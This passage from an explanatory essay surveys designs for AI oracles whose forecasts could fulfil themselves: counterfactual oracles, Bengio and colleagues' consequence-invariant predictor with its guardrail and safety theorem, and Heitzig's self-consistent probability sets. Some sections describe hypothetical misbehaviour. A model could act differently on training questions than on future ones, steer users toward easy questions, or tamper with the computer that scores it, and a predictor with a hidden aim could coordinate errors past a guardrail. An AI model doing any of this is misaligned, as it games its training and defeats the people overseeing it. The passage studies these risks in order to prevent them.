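Another option is to ask the oracle about a world in which it doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes note that people in that world would have good reason to build one, so the oracle might end up predicting what its replacement would say. Ruling out all oracles would prevent this, but such a world could be too different from ours to be informative, and nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict it because questions about it never get resolved. As a compromise, they suggest that the oracle predict what would happen if a much simpler system with fixed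 probabilities had answered instead. This keeps the imagined world closer to the real one and leaves the oracle no self-fulfilling forecast to search for.

### What accurate training leaves open

Developers can also avoid erasures by training on historical data, where a forecast can't affect the label it is scored against. One view is that this is enough, because only careless scoring produces self-fulfilling answers.

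A very capable model could still work out from general knowledge that self-fulfilling answers exist, even if it never saw one in training. That alone doesn't give it a reason to use them, and some people find the scenario far-fetched, but training on historical data can't rule it out. If a model can tell past companies from future ones, it can predict 6 for the past ones and 10.5 for the future ones and get a perfect score in training. Random erasure is stronger here because the oracle has to answer before anyone knows which questions will count. The central argument of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning* is that a model that can't predict the draw can't behave well only on the questions used for training.

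Rubi and Johannes describe several other rules that would fit historical data equally well. An oracle might treat each forecast separately, or it might try to maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. The second kind would benefit from steering people towards asking many easy questions in quick succession, even if that made its current answers somewhat less accurate. An oracle could also aim to be right in hindsight, and use later answers to make earlier ones come true. None of this behaviour would show up in training if the oracle's training answers had no effect on the world.

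They do see some reason for optimism. Training may favour honesty, because a model that reports its honest estimate has less to compute than one that also works out which report would score best. Training may also produce a model that considers each forecast separately. But they know of no reliable way to make either result more likely, or to check for either with current methods.

Erasures don't determine what the model has learned either. Commenters on the same post point out that a real computer does the scoring. A model that minimises the distance between its answer and the outcome behaves just like one that minimises the number the computer records, until it gets a chance to tamper with the computer.

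### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that doesn't need to hide its answers. They train a predictor $Q$ on a fixed dataset $D_n$ to approximate

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. The training objective $J(Q)$ is zero if the predictor matches these updated probabilities exactly and positive otherwise. To keep the predictor from simply imitating people, the dataset separates facts from claims, so an article saying that a drug works counts as evidence that somebody wrote this, not as proof that the drug works.

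They call training consequence-invariant if nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice of which version to keep depends on the effects of using the predictions. This rules out direct rewards for those effects, but also, for example, releasing three versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often.

Bengio and colleagues also express the requirement as a symmetry. The objective must satisfy $J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$ for any relabelling $\sigma$ of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Here $\sigma Q$ is the predictor $Q$ after the same relabelling. An objective that favoured heads would violate this symmetry.

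One example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If a predictor announces a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could drive the number towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because swapping up and down turns 10 into −10, and it has to treat the two alike. At zero, it has to announce 50%. But it could still steer the number towards zero, since that treats both directions alike.

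### Choosing what to release

The predictor also has to answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts. For a question $y$ in context $x$, let $\tilde Q$ be the prediction that the system releases. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an intervention, something set from outside, so the predictor estimates what would happen for each possible release $q$. Separate code, called the scaffold, can then look for a release that remains correct after people react:

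$$q=Q\bigl(y\mid x,\mathrm{do}(\tilde Q=q)\bigr).$$

There may be several solutions or none. The scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the release with the lower predicted probability of harm. In the ECMO example, forecasts of 0% and 30% survival are both correct, and this criterion selects 30%.

If no release is correct, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose the one with the smallest error, which gives a poor result in the original ward. Announcing exactly 30% leads staff to treat nobody, so 40% of patients deteriorate, an error of 10 points. Every other announcement has a larger error. Announcing 40% is wrong by 30 points, but it leads staff to treat everyone, so only 10% deteriorate. A person has to choose the criterion for selecting a release, and that choice greatly affects how many patients deteriorate here.

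The scaffold also contains a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if those estimates are systematically too low.

Observations of what happened after a release may enter the dataset for the next version, so the design doesn't remove the ordinary feedback loop through the records. It relies on the next predictor to model earlier predictions, and the treatments they prompted, as causes of the outcomes in its data.

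### What the safety theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact target $P_n$ is consequence-invariant. Real training only approximates it, so their main theorem concerns the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor along the way, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm above a chosen limit. At every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

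Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by their training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a hundred, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten million.

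The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, but the theorem is reassuring only if the product is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to miss 100 dangerous messages for each user. If each miss had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They don't rely on independence, and a predictor with a hidden aim would make those errors together. They argue that consequence-invariant training provides no signal that selects for such an aim, so $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small as well.

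In practice, nobody can calculate either quantity directly. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that an estimate is too low, but finding none wouldn't prove the estimate right. The argument also separately assumes that the exact target is safe behind the guardrail, which may not hold because many individually acceptable answers could add up to serious harm. It doesn't cover mistakes from limited data, deliberate misuse, or several predictors that influence one another, which is the situation where the counterfactual oracle fails.

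Parts of the system exist only as requirements. Bengio and colleagues don't provide a finished method for separating facts from claims, and they acknowledge that consequence-invariant training is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. How their formal symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences is still partly unresolved.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig wants predictions to keep their influence, but he doesn't want the system to choose which one to make. In his startup example, announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success makes that number correct. An oracle that picks one makes a decision about the founder's future that she never asked it to make. He proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, according to a rule fixed in advance.

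Let $f(C)$ be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set $C$. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if

$$C=\{f(C'):C'\subseteq C\}.$$

If a reader narrows the answer down to any part $C'$ and acts on that, the resulting chance will still be in the set. Every number in the set also results from some such reading. Many sets can meet this condition, including some too wide to be useful, but Heitzig proves that a smallest one always exists, and the oracle reports it.

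The construction starts with the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. It then adds the chance that would result from announcing this number, then the chances that would result from announcing every combination of the numbers collected so far, and continues until nothing new appears. This can take infinitely many steps, but rounding the answers makes the number of steps finite.

The result is simplest when the answer has to be an interval, higher forecasts never lower the outcome, announcing a range never causes a more extreme reaction than the numbers within it would, and the reaction has no sudden jumps. The interval then runs from the outcome without a forecast, which is the counterfactual oracle's answer, to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated asking would reach. For the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, it would be 6 to 10.5.

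For the startup, the interval is 10% to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because a founder who starts from 40% and keeps updating on the oracle's answers ends up at 10%. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-fulfilling number, which gives 10% to 90%. Neither version lets the oracle choose its answer, but its designers have to decide between a narrower interval and one that treats all the possibilities alike.

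Heitzig offers his rule as a way for Bengio and colleagues' scaffold to choose between consistent predictions, although the scaffold releases one answer and his rule produces a set. He leaves open how to estimate people's reactions to sets that no oracle has announced, since outcomes are observed only for the announcement actually made.

In the original ward, the smallest self-consistent set is 10% and 40%, the two numbers the retrained models alternated between. This assumes that staff who see both numbers treat either everyone or no one. A conditional forecast contains the same two numbers, but the clinician also learns from it which one applies if she treats the patient.
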